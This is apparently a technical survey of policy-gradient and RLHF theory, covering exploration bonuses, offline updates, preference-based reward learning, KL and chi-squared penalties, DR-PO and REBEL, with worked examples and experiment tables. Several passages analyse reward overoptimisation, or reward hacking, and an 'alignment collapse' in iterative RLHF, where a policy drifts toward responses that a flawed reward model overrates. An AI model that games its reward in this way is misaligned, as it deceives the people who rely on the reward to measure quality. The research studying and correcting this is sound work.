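$$b(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \ \text{if}\ \ \phi(s,a)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s,a)\ge\kappa_0,\quad\text{and 0 otherwise}.$$

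Here Σ is the sum of the feature covariance matrices of the earlier policies plus a small multiple of the identity, λI, and κ₀ is a threshold. The bonus equals the largest possible value, so reaching an unfamiliar pair is at least as attractive as any known reward. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the test depends only on how often the policies visited that pair. For λ = 1 and κ₀ = 0.1, the bonus disappears once the pair's shares of visits under the earlier policies add up to more than 9. A pair that accounts for half of each policy's visits loses its bonus after 19 policies.

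In linear MDPs, PC-PG comes within ε of any comparison policy using a number of samples polynomial in 1/(1−γ), 1/ε, the logarithm of the number of actions, and a measure of the effective number of features. If the features are imperfect, an extra loss of √(2|𝒜|ε_bias)/(1−γ) remains, where ε_bias is the transfer error. Exploration therefore removes the need for a well-chosen starting distribution, but the features must still generalise to good states.

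PC-PG's advantage over worst-case guarantees is clearest when an algorithm groups similar states and treats each group as a single state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the grouping introduces an error of 0.1 in states where the comparison policy spends 1% of its time, and none elsewhere. PC-PG's bound on the loss is then 2, while the usual worst-case bound is 10, the largest possible value.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to nonlinear critics in *Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies*. Their algorithm, ENIAC, gives a bonus to a state-action pair if two functions in the critic's class agree closely on the policy cover's data but disagree about that pair. The number of exploration rounds is polynomial in the class's eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of points can be if a function's value at each point can't be predicted from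 its values at the earlier ones. This dimension is about the number of features for linear functions, but it can grow exponentially with the input dimension for even very small ReLU networks, so ENIAC's guarantee is no evidence that exploration takes few rounds with a large network.

A language model that answers each prompt once has to find good responses, but it does not have to search for prompts. A bonus for unfamiliar text would mostly reward nonsense, because nearly all possible responses are unfamiliar and bad.

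### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with only offline data cannot explore, so it is limited to the dataset's coverage. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) studies policy updates in this setting. It assumes a pessimistic critic, which is designed not to overestimate a policy's value, so that the policy does not come to favour actions that only appear good for lack of data.

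An earlier algorithm, PSPI, applies the mirror descent step separately in each state. Its original guarantee contains log|𝒜|, which can be large for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, log|𝒜| is 1,082, and if rewards are at most 1, the bound on the policy's average regret after 100 iterations is 2.3. Li and colleagues replace log|𝒜| with the KL divergence between the comparison and starting policies, as in the tabular theorem. If the starting policy gives the desired response a probability of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.11. The number of actions is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but sampling can still be hard because PSPI defines the policy only through its critics.

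The main obstacle arises when the policy has its own parameters, which all states share. For example, suppose two prompts each have a left and a right answer, and the policy's single parameter sets the probability of answering "left" to both. Only "left" earns a reward of 1 on the first prompt, and only "right" does on the second. If the prompts are equally common in the data, every policy earns an average of 0.5 there. In use, however, always answering "left" earns 0.9 if the first prompt makes up 90% of cases, but 0.1 if the second does. The data don't show which prompt will be more common in use, so any choice of policy falls at least 0.4 short of the best such policy in one of the two cases.

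Li and colleagues call this contextual coupling. They prove that any update based only on statistics of the data distribution can suffer a constant loss per step, even with exact values, unlimited data and good coverage. State-by-state updates avoid this because they do well on each prompt separately, regardless of how the prompts are mixed. With shared parameters, a gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another, so a small average loss on the data doesn't guarantee a small loss on a different mixture of prompts.

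Squared errors cannot cancel in this way, so their average under the comparison policy is at most C times their average under the data, where C is the concentrability coefficient over state-action pairs. Li and colleagues therefore return to compatible function approximation and regress the critic's advantages on the log-probability gradients, using the offline data without reweighting. The average regret has an optimisation term that shrinks as 1/√K, an estimation term that shrinks with more data, and a floor of order √(Cε), where ε is the smallest achievable squared error. In the two-prompt example with both answers equally likely, C is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 and ε is 0.25, so √(Cε) is 0.95, which is above the unavoidable loss of 0.4.

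A second update minimises the largest average error under any reweighting of the data by factors of up to C. Its floor is never higher than √(Cε), but it needs a reasonably accurate value for C. If the data come from the comparison policy, no reweighting is needed and the update only has to match an average. It then usually amounts to a step towards imitating the data, as in supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. In a small test of this case, the second update approached the comparison policy's performance, while the regression settled at a worse policy.

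For a large network, the compatibility assumption is again the doubtful one. Sharing a representation between the policy and the critic makes a good fit more likely, but the theorem requires the fitting error to be small at every step of training.

The table compares the results. "Assumed" in the last column means that the guarantee relies on the data already covering the states a good policy visits. If the data do not cover those states, the algorithm needs separate exploration.

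| Result | Policy class | Key assumption | Rate, up to an error floor | Coverage of good states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural natural gradient, Wang and colleagues | Very wide two-layer networks | Features stay near their random start and can represent all Q-functions | 1/√T | Assumed |
| AMPO, Alfano and colleagues | Any network with a projection | Small squared error in fitting the mirror descent target | 1/T, or linear with growing steps | Assumed |
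| DAPO, Xiong and colleagues | Any network with a softmax | Small KL loss and bounded probability ratios | Linear with growing steps; 1/T for regularised version | Assumed |
| RDA2C, Peng and colleagues | Softmax or Gaussian of a fitted score | Accurate advantages and fit to replayed data | Finite-time bound, no faster rate claimed | Assumed |
| Mirror descent, Sherman and colleagues | Convex classes | Variational gradient dominance | K^{−2/3}, or K^{−2/7} with entropy | Implicit in C⋆; also needs random actions |
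| PC-PG, Agarwal and colleagues | Softmax of linear critics, with bonuses | Linear MDP or small transfer error | Polynomial number of samples | Built during training |
| ENIAC, Feng and colleagues | Policies with nonlinear critics | Bounded eluder dimension | Polynomial number of exploration rounds | Built during training |
| Offline regression, Li and colleagues | Smooth parametric policies | Pessimistic critic compatible with the policy | 1/√K | Assumed; exploration impossible |

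## Optimising a reward learned from human preferences

The guarantees so far assume that the reward is known. In RLHF, the algorithm maximises a learned reward r̂, although the goal is to maximise the true reward r*.

### Three sources of error

Let π* be any comparison policy and π̂ the policy that training finds. Adding and subtracting the learned reward of each policy gives an exact identity, which is the starting point for the analysis by Xiong and colleagues:

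$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r^\star]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^\star]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r^\star-\hat r]}_{\text{error on the comparison policy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^\star]}_{\text{error on the policy found}}.$$

Convergence theorems for the natural policy gradient bound only the middle term. The first term is large if the reward model underrates good responses, and the last term is large if the reward model overrates the responses that the trained policy produces.

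Suppose the learned reward in the running example swaps B and C, so that B scores 1 and C scores 0.5. Natural gradient steps with η = 1 then have this effect:

| Steps | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.659 | 0.413 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.502 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 |

The algorithm converges to B, as the theorems imply, and loses 0.5 of true reward compared with always answering C. The three terms are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The optimisation error is negative because B has a higher learned reward than C. After about five steps, the true reward starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising, which is a mild case of overoptimisation, also called reward hacking.

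The reward model's error on the trained policy's responses is usually the hardest to control, because training selects responses for their high scores. If ten responses are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score will be too high by 0.31 on average, even though each score is unbiased.

### What comparisons reveal about the reward

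Given n comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where 𝓡 is the class of reward functions.

Suppose people compare pairs of responses sampled from the starting policy in the running example. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 540 contain the same response twice and carry no information. About 280 compare A with B, 140 compare A with C, and only 40 compare B with C. By the usual large-sample formula, the estimated reward difference between C and B has a standard error of 0.19. The true difference is 0.5, so the reward model ranks the two wrongly about 0.4% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.59 and the error rate is about 20%. If the starting policy instead gave B probability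 0.998 and the other two responses 0.001 each, it would take about 60,000 pairs to match the accuracy that 1,000 pairs give here.

For a linear reward θ·φ(x,y), Xiong and colleagues express the same effect as a bound. The error in the estimated difference between two responses is at most

$$\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\ \|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top},$$

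where Δφ_i is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and ‖v‖_M is √(vᵀMv). The first factor is large if few comparisons differ in the same direction as y and y′. The second is of order √d/s, ignoring the regularisation term, where d is the number of features and s is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the possible range of rewards.

This slope shrinks exponentially as the range grows. It is 0.2 for reward differences of up to 1, but 0.00005 for differences of up to 10. People would choose the better response 99.995% of the time if the difference were 10 and 99.999% of the time if it were 12, so telling these two cases apart takes a very large number of comparisons.

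Neural reward models are harder to analyse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that an earlier bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that more data cannot remove. They prove a bound on the parameter error that shrinks as √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters. Its main condition is that the comparisons provide information about every direction in parameter space. However, n comparisons can cover at most n directions, so the condition fails when a reward model has more parameters than there are comparisons, as is usual for language models.

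### The optimum under a fixed reference

RLHF limits the damage from reward errors with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. Putting π_ref in place of the current policy and β in place of 1/η in the earlier mirror descent solution gives the optimum

$$\pi_\beta(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is the normalising sum. In the running example with the true rewards and β = 0.5, the unnormalised weights are 0.7, 0.2e and 0.1e². Dividing by their sum, 1.983, gives probabilities of 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, with the expected reward of 0.510 that the regularised updates approached earlier.

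With the swapped rewards, the optimum is (0.286, 0.603, 0.111), which earns a true reward of 0.413. Two steps in the table above give the same policy. In general, T natural gradient steps from the reference without a penalty multiply its probabilities by exp(ηTr), which gives the optimum for β = 1/(ηT). Stopping early is therefore equivalent to adding a KL penalty for a single prompt and exact updates.

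The penalty also changes the three-part split. Xiong and colleagues show that if π̂ is the exact optimum for the learned reward, the middle term becomes −β KL(π*‖π̂). When π* is the optimum for the true reward, the three terms in the example are 0.049, −0.155 and 0.246, so replacing π* with π̂ lowers the penalised objective by 0.140.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the formula for π_β around to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives

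$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences. Substituting the rest into the likelihood gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$-\sum_{i}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+|x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-|x_i)}\Big).$$

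In the example, the log-ratio is 1.316 for C and −0.684 for A. Half the difference between them is 1, the true difference in reward.

DPO is ordinary supervised training on a fixed dataset, with no sampling and no policy gradient. If the policy and reward classes match, it has the same solution as fitting a reward model and then optimising it exactly, so errors in the learned reward carry over to the policy. Suppose the data contain a single comparison of A and C, in which the labeller preferred C. The loss keeps falling as the probability of C relative to A grows without limit, whatever the value of β. An unrestricted reward model has the same problem. Xiong and colleagues point out that a separate reward model can need fewer comparisons, because the number depends on the complexity of the reward. For a simple criterion such as politeness, the reward can be much less complex than a language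 model.

### Restarting from the offline data

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan et al., 2024) proves a single guarantee that covers both natural gradient updates and a learned reward. Its algorithm, DR-PO, first fits a reward model to comparisons. In each iteration, it then takes responses from a dataset that the supervised model generated, cuts each one off at a random token, and has the current policy complete it. It estimates the Q-values by regression on the learned rewards of these completions, then updates the policy by a mirror descent step with both KL penalties.

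The dataset provides the kind of starting distribution that the theory of function approximation assumes, because it includes states that a good policy would visit even if the current policy rarely reaches them.

For responses of H tokens with a total reward of at most r_max, the gap in true reward after T iterations is, with high probability, at most

$$\big(\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{resp}}}+\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{near}}}\big)\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}+2H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tok}}}\;\epsilon_Q+\frac{2H^{3/2}r_{\max}\log C_{\mathrm{tok}}}{\sqrt T}+\beta H\log C_{\mathrm{tok}}.$$

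The reward error ε_reward shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, and the regression error ε_Q as the inverse square root of the number of completions per iteration. C_resp and C_tok are the comparison policy's concentrability coefficients for full responses and single tokens, respectively. The terms of the bound match the three-part split. √C_resp·ε_reward bounds the error on the comparison policy, √C_near·ε_reward bounds the error on the policy found, and the rest is optimisation error.

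The weak point is C_near, the largest probability ratio between the supervised model and any policy whose KL divergence from it is at most T·r_max/β in every state. Chang and colleagues note that C_near is always finite, but it can be very large. For H = 1, r_max = 1, C_tok = 10 and a target gap of 0.1, their settings are T ≈ 19,000 and β ≈ 0.014, so the limit on the KL divergence is about 1.3 million. Practically every policy meets this limit, since even a policy that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of only log(1/p), where p is the supervised model's probability of that response. C_near is then one divided by the probability of the supervised model's least likely response, and the theorem in effect requires the comparisons to cover every response.

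The experiments use PPO-style updates. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and had GPT-4 compare 600 of its summaries with human ones:

| Method | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 31.6% | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 16.8 |

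In a single-seed test, the win rate rose from 60.7% to 68.5%, though not steadily, as the share of restarts increased from zero to 100%. DR-PO also did better than PPO and DPO on news articles without further training, and on a dialogue dataset at three model sizes of up to 6.9 billion parameters. But the summarisation experiments restarted from human-written summaries, whereas the theorem assumes text from the supervised model, so some of the gain may come from the quality of the human text.

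### Collecting comparisons during training

New comparisons can fill gaps in the original data. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) extends PC-PG, the exploration algorithm based on a growing policy cover, to unknown rewards. In each phase, people compare trajectories that start from the policy cover with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy. The algorithm then fits a reward to all of that phase's comparisons, adds the exploration bonus, and takes T natural gradient steps.

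For linear rewards, the bound on the gap contains the usual transfer error, a 1/√T optimisation term, and a reward term that shrinks as M^{−1/4}, where M is the number of comparisons per phase. Reducing the reward term tenfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

Du and colleagues use this result to explain why RLHF needs little human feedback. The reward stays fixed during the T policy updates of each phase, while every update needs new trajectories. If a phase needs about as many comparisons as one update needs trajectories, the ratio of comparisons to trajectories is about 1/T. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the two requirements scale at the same rate and ignores their constants. The reward term also contains a factor that grows exponentially with trajectory length, again because σ is flat for large differences. With γ = 0.9, trajectories of about ten steps and a reward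 parameter vector of norm at most 1, this factor is about 22,000, and offsetting it would take about 10¹⁷ times as many comparisons.

Their second algorithm represents the reward, the policy and the Q-values with very wide two-layer networks. For networks of width m, its bound has an extra approximation error of order m^{−1/16}, so reducing this error tenfold requires networks 10¹⁶ times wider. Another term in the bound grows in proportion to m unless the number of phases grows too.

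Xiong and colleagues study iterative RLHF with linear rewards and a KL penalty towards the original model. In each round, one policy is the best response to the current reward estimate. A second policy explores by choosing responses whose reward difference from the first policy's is most uncertain, but it may move away from the first only as far as the information gained justifies. People compare the two policies' responses, and the reward model trains on all comparisons so far. After about d log d rounds and on the order of d²/(s²ε²) comparisons, at least one round's policy is within ε of the optimum for the penalised objective. This result requires no coverage in the original dataset. For d = 10, s = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 250,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

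The theorem assumes that each round finds the exact optimum π_β for its reward estimate. The regularised natural policy gradient converges linearly to this optimum, so it can approximate it closely. Uncertainty is harder to measure, because there is no reliable formula for it in neural networks. Practical versions instead form the second policy by taking the best of n samples from the first, or by using a checkpoint from a different point in training. An iterative DPO variant of the method, starting from a supervised model with 7 billion parameters, reached a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

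Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, remove the reward model altogether without using DPO's formula, which does not hold when the environment is random. Their algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction v and samples N pairs of trajectories, one from the old policy and one from the new. M people judge each pair. If a fraction p of them prefer the new trajectory, σ⁻¹(p) estimates the difference in reward. The average of these differences estimates how much the value changes along v, and so gives an estimate of the policy gradient:

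$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_j)\Big)v,$$

where μ is the size of the change and d is the number of parameters.

Every comparison involves the current policy, so no reward model can become outdated, but the algorithm needs an enormous number of judgements. The bound for reaching a squared gradient norm of ε is of order d⁸H³/ε⁵, where H is the length of a trajectory. Even for d = 10, H = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹³. The guarantee also covers only the size of the gradient, which can be tiny on a plateau far from the optimum. In a simulated grid world with random moves, the algorithm used a million simulated judgements per update and reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a reward model and −4.13 for DPO.

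### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

With a fixed dataset, the standard remedy in theory is pessimism, which here means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each response's estimated reward. If the learned reward never exceeds the true one, it cannot overestimate the value of the policy found. Xiong and colleagues prove for linear rewards that the remaining gap to a comparison policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. For neural networks, a common approximation is to train several reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores from the average.

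A KL penalty does not have this property, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue. If the comparisons come from the reference model, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the reward error on a new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-r^\star]\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^\star)^2\big]},\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

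The coefficient C^π equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, where the divergence is defined as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it can be small even when C^π is very large.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores all ordinary responses to a prompt at 0.5, but gives one worthless response 1 instead of 0. If that response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, the reward model's mean squared error under that policy is only 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.03, however, the KL-penalised optimum gives the worthless response a probability of 95%, and the true expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.03. The KL divergence is about 13, and Xiong and colleagues cite training runs in which it exceeded 25. C^π is about 900,000, so the danger would have been visible from the inequality above.

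Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The optimal ratio z = π/π_ref then satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{const},$$

where the constant depends only on the prompt. For rewards between 0 and R, no response can become more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference, while the limit for a KL penalty alone is about e^{R/β}. In the example, the worthless response becomes 15 times as likely and still has a probability of only 0.0015%.

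Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log z in DPO with z + log z and clips the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. The KL term is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a probability to exactly zero, in which case the formula for the reward no longer holds. The KL term's weight matters little, since *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), a longer version of the paper, proves the same guarantee for any weight between 0 and 1.

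With the best choice of β, the gap between χPO's policy and any comparison policy π* is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least 1−δ. Here V bounds the differences in implied reward, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class, which must contain the optimum of the penalised objective. Only the comparison policy needs good coverage. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model and appears in earlier guarantees too. The best β depends on the unknown C^{π*}, and without this knowledge the bound contains C^{π*} instead of its square root.

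Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which χPO's error shrinks as 1/√n, but DPO's shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best β for each. At these rates, reducing the error to a tenth of its level at 1,000 comparisons would take 100,000 comparisons for χPO and 10³⁰ for DPO. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, as several groups have proposed, does not help here. The known guarantees for that approach require a convex policy class, which language models do not have.

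When the reward model is right, the stronger penalty lowers the expected reward. In the running example with the true rewards and β = 0.5, the combined penalty gives C a probability of 0.19 and an expected reward of 0.32, compared with 0.37 and 0.51 for KL alone. It also limits the probability of a rare response that is excellent. One would therefore use a smaller β with χPO, where a small β is safer than it is with DPO.

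The TL;DR experiments, with three seeds per setting, show this difference:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting for both methods, their win rates are within one percentage point of each other. χPO degrades much less at poor settings. Its win rate still fell by more than eight points with longer training at β = 0.05, so it reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it.

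### Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

Many developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses, which corrects the model's errors on the kinds of responses the policy now produces. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this creates another problem, because the policy's responses determine the next reward model but the ordinary policy gradient treats the reward as fixed.

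They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy has parameters θ, and retraining gives the reward model the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise its loss on the policy's responses. If J(θ,φ) is the penalised learned reward, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\phi^\star(\theta))=\nabla_\theta J+\Big(\frac{d\phi^\star}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J.$$

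Standard iterative RLHF uses only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues prove that including the second term is equivalent to adding a correction to each response's reward. The correction measures how much the policy's average score would rise if that response were given more weight in retraining.

The running example shows how this can help. Suppose the reward model always gives B and C the same score, and retraining fits it by least squares to the true rewards of the policy's responses. A then scores 0, while B and C both score 0.667, the average of their true rewards weighted by their probabilities. The ordinary gradient keeps B twice as likely as C, so the expected reward never exceeds 2/3. But moving probability from B to C would raise their shared score at the next retraining. The correction adds −0.167 to B's score and +0.333 to C's, which restores their true rewards of 0.5 and 1,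 so the policy learns to answer C.

If the reward model could score B and C separately, retraining would fit both exactly and the correction would be zero. This agrees with small neural-network experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, in which failure was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. The policy first approached the best action and then drifted away from it, a failure they call alignment collapse. The correction does not always restore the true reward as well as it does here, because it favours responses that raise future scores, which need not make the scores more accurate.

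The exact correction requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, and the theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which is false for large networks. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose two approximations. The first penalises responses that the reward model overrates, in proportion to the squared gradient of their score, but it requires knowing the true preference. The second infers the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in the latest retraining, on the basis that a score that fell was probably too high.

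They tested both on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another model's preferences in place of human ones. In each of 500 iterations, the policy trained on the best of eight responses according to the reward model, with or without a correction. A third model then compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The first approximation won 440 comparisons against standard iterative RLHF and lost 256, but unlike the standard method, it had access to the true preferences when choosing responses. The second, which also lacked that access, won 242, lost 201 and tied 374.

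## Computing the step by regression on rewards: REBEL and the Kimi models

The mirror descent step has a known solution, π_t·exp(ηr)/Z, whether the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks answers. A language model has too many possible responses to store that solution as a table, so training has to find weights that produce probabilities close to it. Several recent methods do this by least squares, without a value model or a Fisher matrix.

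### The log-ratio as a prediction of the reward

Taking the logarithm of the solution gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}=\eta\,r(x,y)-\log Z_t(x).$$

The left side is the log-ratio of the response. It can be computed for any response by summing the token log-probabilities under the new weights and subtracting their sum under the old weights. In the running example with η = 1, log Z is 0.264, so the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.264, 0.236 and 0.736, which are their rewards minus 0.264.

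One can therefore treat the log-ratio divided by η as a prediction of the reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Training samples responses from the current policy and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of this prediction. If the predictions are exact, the network is already the improved policy. (DPO relies on the same identity, with the fixed reference in place of π_t.)

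The obstacle is the partition function Z, which sums over every possible response. An estimate from a few samples can be far off when η is large. In the running example with η = 20, response C accounts for 99.99% of Z, although the policy gives it a probability of only 0.1. C is missing from 43% of groups of eight sampled responses, and the estimate of log Z is then at most 10, while the true value is 17.7. An estimate that is too low raises the target for every sampled response to the prompt, good or bad.

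Averaging the identity over the current policy's responses splits the troublesome term in two:

$$\log Z_t(x)=\eta\,\bar r(x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where r̄ is the current policy's mean reward on the prompt. In the example, 0.264 is 0.2 plus 0.064. The mean reward is easy to estimate, but the KL divergence depends on the policy that training has yet to find. The methods below differ mainly in what they do about this second part.

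### REBEL: two responses per prompt

Because log Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the identity for one response from the identity for another. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, build their algorithm on this. For each prompt, it draws a response y from the current policy and a second response y′ from a base distribution ν, which can be the current policy again or an existing dataset. It then minimises

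$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\Big)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

If the error is zero for every pair, the log-ratio minus ηr is the same for all responses to a prompt. Since the new probabilities sum to one, this constant must be −log Z, so the solution is the mirror descent step.

The natural policy gradient appears when one solves the regression approximately. A Gauss-Newton step replaces the log-ratio with its linear approximation ψ·Δ, where ψ is the gradient of the log-probability and Δ the change in the parameters, and solves the resulting linear problem. If both responses come from the current policy, the solution satisfies

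$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi-\psi')(\psi-\psi')^{\top}\big]\,\Delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi-\psi')(r-r')\big].$$

The two responses are independent and ψ averages to zero, so the matrix on the left is 2F and the right side is 2η times the policy gradient. This gives Δ = ηF†∇J, the natural gradient step. For log-linear policies, the difference between two log-ratios is exactly linear in the parameters, so the full REBEL solution is the same as the natural gradient step. REBEL and the natural gradient differ only when the policy is nonlinear in its parameters, as a neural network is. In a restricted policy class, both only approximate the mirror descent step.

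In practice, REBEL takes ordinary gradient steps on its loss. Sun and Aggarwal (2025) point out in their lecture notes, *RL via Regressing Relative Rewards*, that the first such step is REINFORCE with the other response's reward as the baseline, an estimator known as RLOO. As the number of gradient steps per batch grows, the update moves from the plain policy gradient towards the natural one. The correction for rare responses takes longest to appear, because a response with probability 0.001 occurs in only one pair in 500 and has little influence on the loss until the network has fitted the common responses.

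### What the theorem needs

No network predicts every reward difference exactly. The guarantee in *REBEL* asks only for a small average error. Let ε bound the mean squared error of the regression at every iteration, measured on new pairs from the same distributions as the training pairs. Let C be the largest ratio π*(y|x)/ν(y|x) for a comparison policy π*. With a suitable η, at least one policy from T iterations then has a gap to π* of order

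$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\,\epsilon}.$$

More iterations cannot reduce the second term, as with the earlier bounds for function approximation. But drawing one response from π_t and one from ν covers both the current and the comparison policy, so this bound avoids Q-NPG's extra factor for the number of actions.

The choice of ν matters more than the formula suggests, because an offline dataset with good responses can reveal mistakes that barely show up in the policy's own samples. The earlier policy gives B a probability of 0.998 and A and C 0.001 each. If the regression cannot tell B from C and ν is the current policy, the mean squared error is only 0.0005, but the coefficient is 1,000 for the policy that always answers C, so the second term is about 0.7. If ν instead produces C a quarter of the time and B otherwise, the error rises to 0.06, which is easier to detect. The coefficient falls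 to 4, and the second term is 0.5, the true loss from missing C. However, Gao and colleagues set ν to the current policy in most of their experiments.

REBEL argues that the regression error ε should be small because large language models are flexible enough to represent reward differences. That is plausible on average, though REBEL also says the error at individual responses will almost certainly not be small.

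### Summarisation and chat

The first tests used the same summarisation task as the DR-PO experiments, with GPT-4 again as the judge, and the Pythia family of models, which are small and old by current standards. The win rates against human summaries, in per cent, were:

| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
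| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

At the largest size, REBEL's lead over PPO is much smaller than the standard deviation across its three seeds, which is 1.7 points, and the PPO figure comes from a different paper. At the middle size, REBEL leads by 2.8 points, about twice the standard deviation. But Chang and colleagues measured 62.3% for PPO on the same task with a model of the same size, so two implementations of PPO can differ by more than PPO and REBEL do here.

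Iterative DPO is a better control because it generates pairs in the same way as REBEL but uses a different loss, which depends only on which response scored higher. REBEL's loss also uses the size of the difference, and REBEL scored seven to eight points higher than iterative DPO at both model sizes where Gao and colleagues compared them. REBEL also needed less memory and time than PPO because it trains no value model.

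In a larger-batch experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, as scored by a reward model. One iteration raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 48.3%, and a second raised it to 50.0%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the score rose from 22.3 to 34.5 after one iteration but fell to 30.4 after the second and 30.0 after the third. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Overoptimisation of the reward model would produce the same pattern, and the theorem rules out neither explanation.

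### Conversations with several turns

REBEL treats a response as the end of the episode. In a conversation, the user replies, and the quality of an early answer becomes clear only later. The common shortcut is to train on the last turn and treat the earlier turns as a long prompt, but then the model learns from histories that another model wrote. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUEL, an algorithm that extends the regression to multi-turn conversations.

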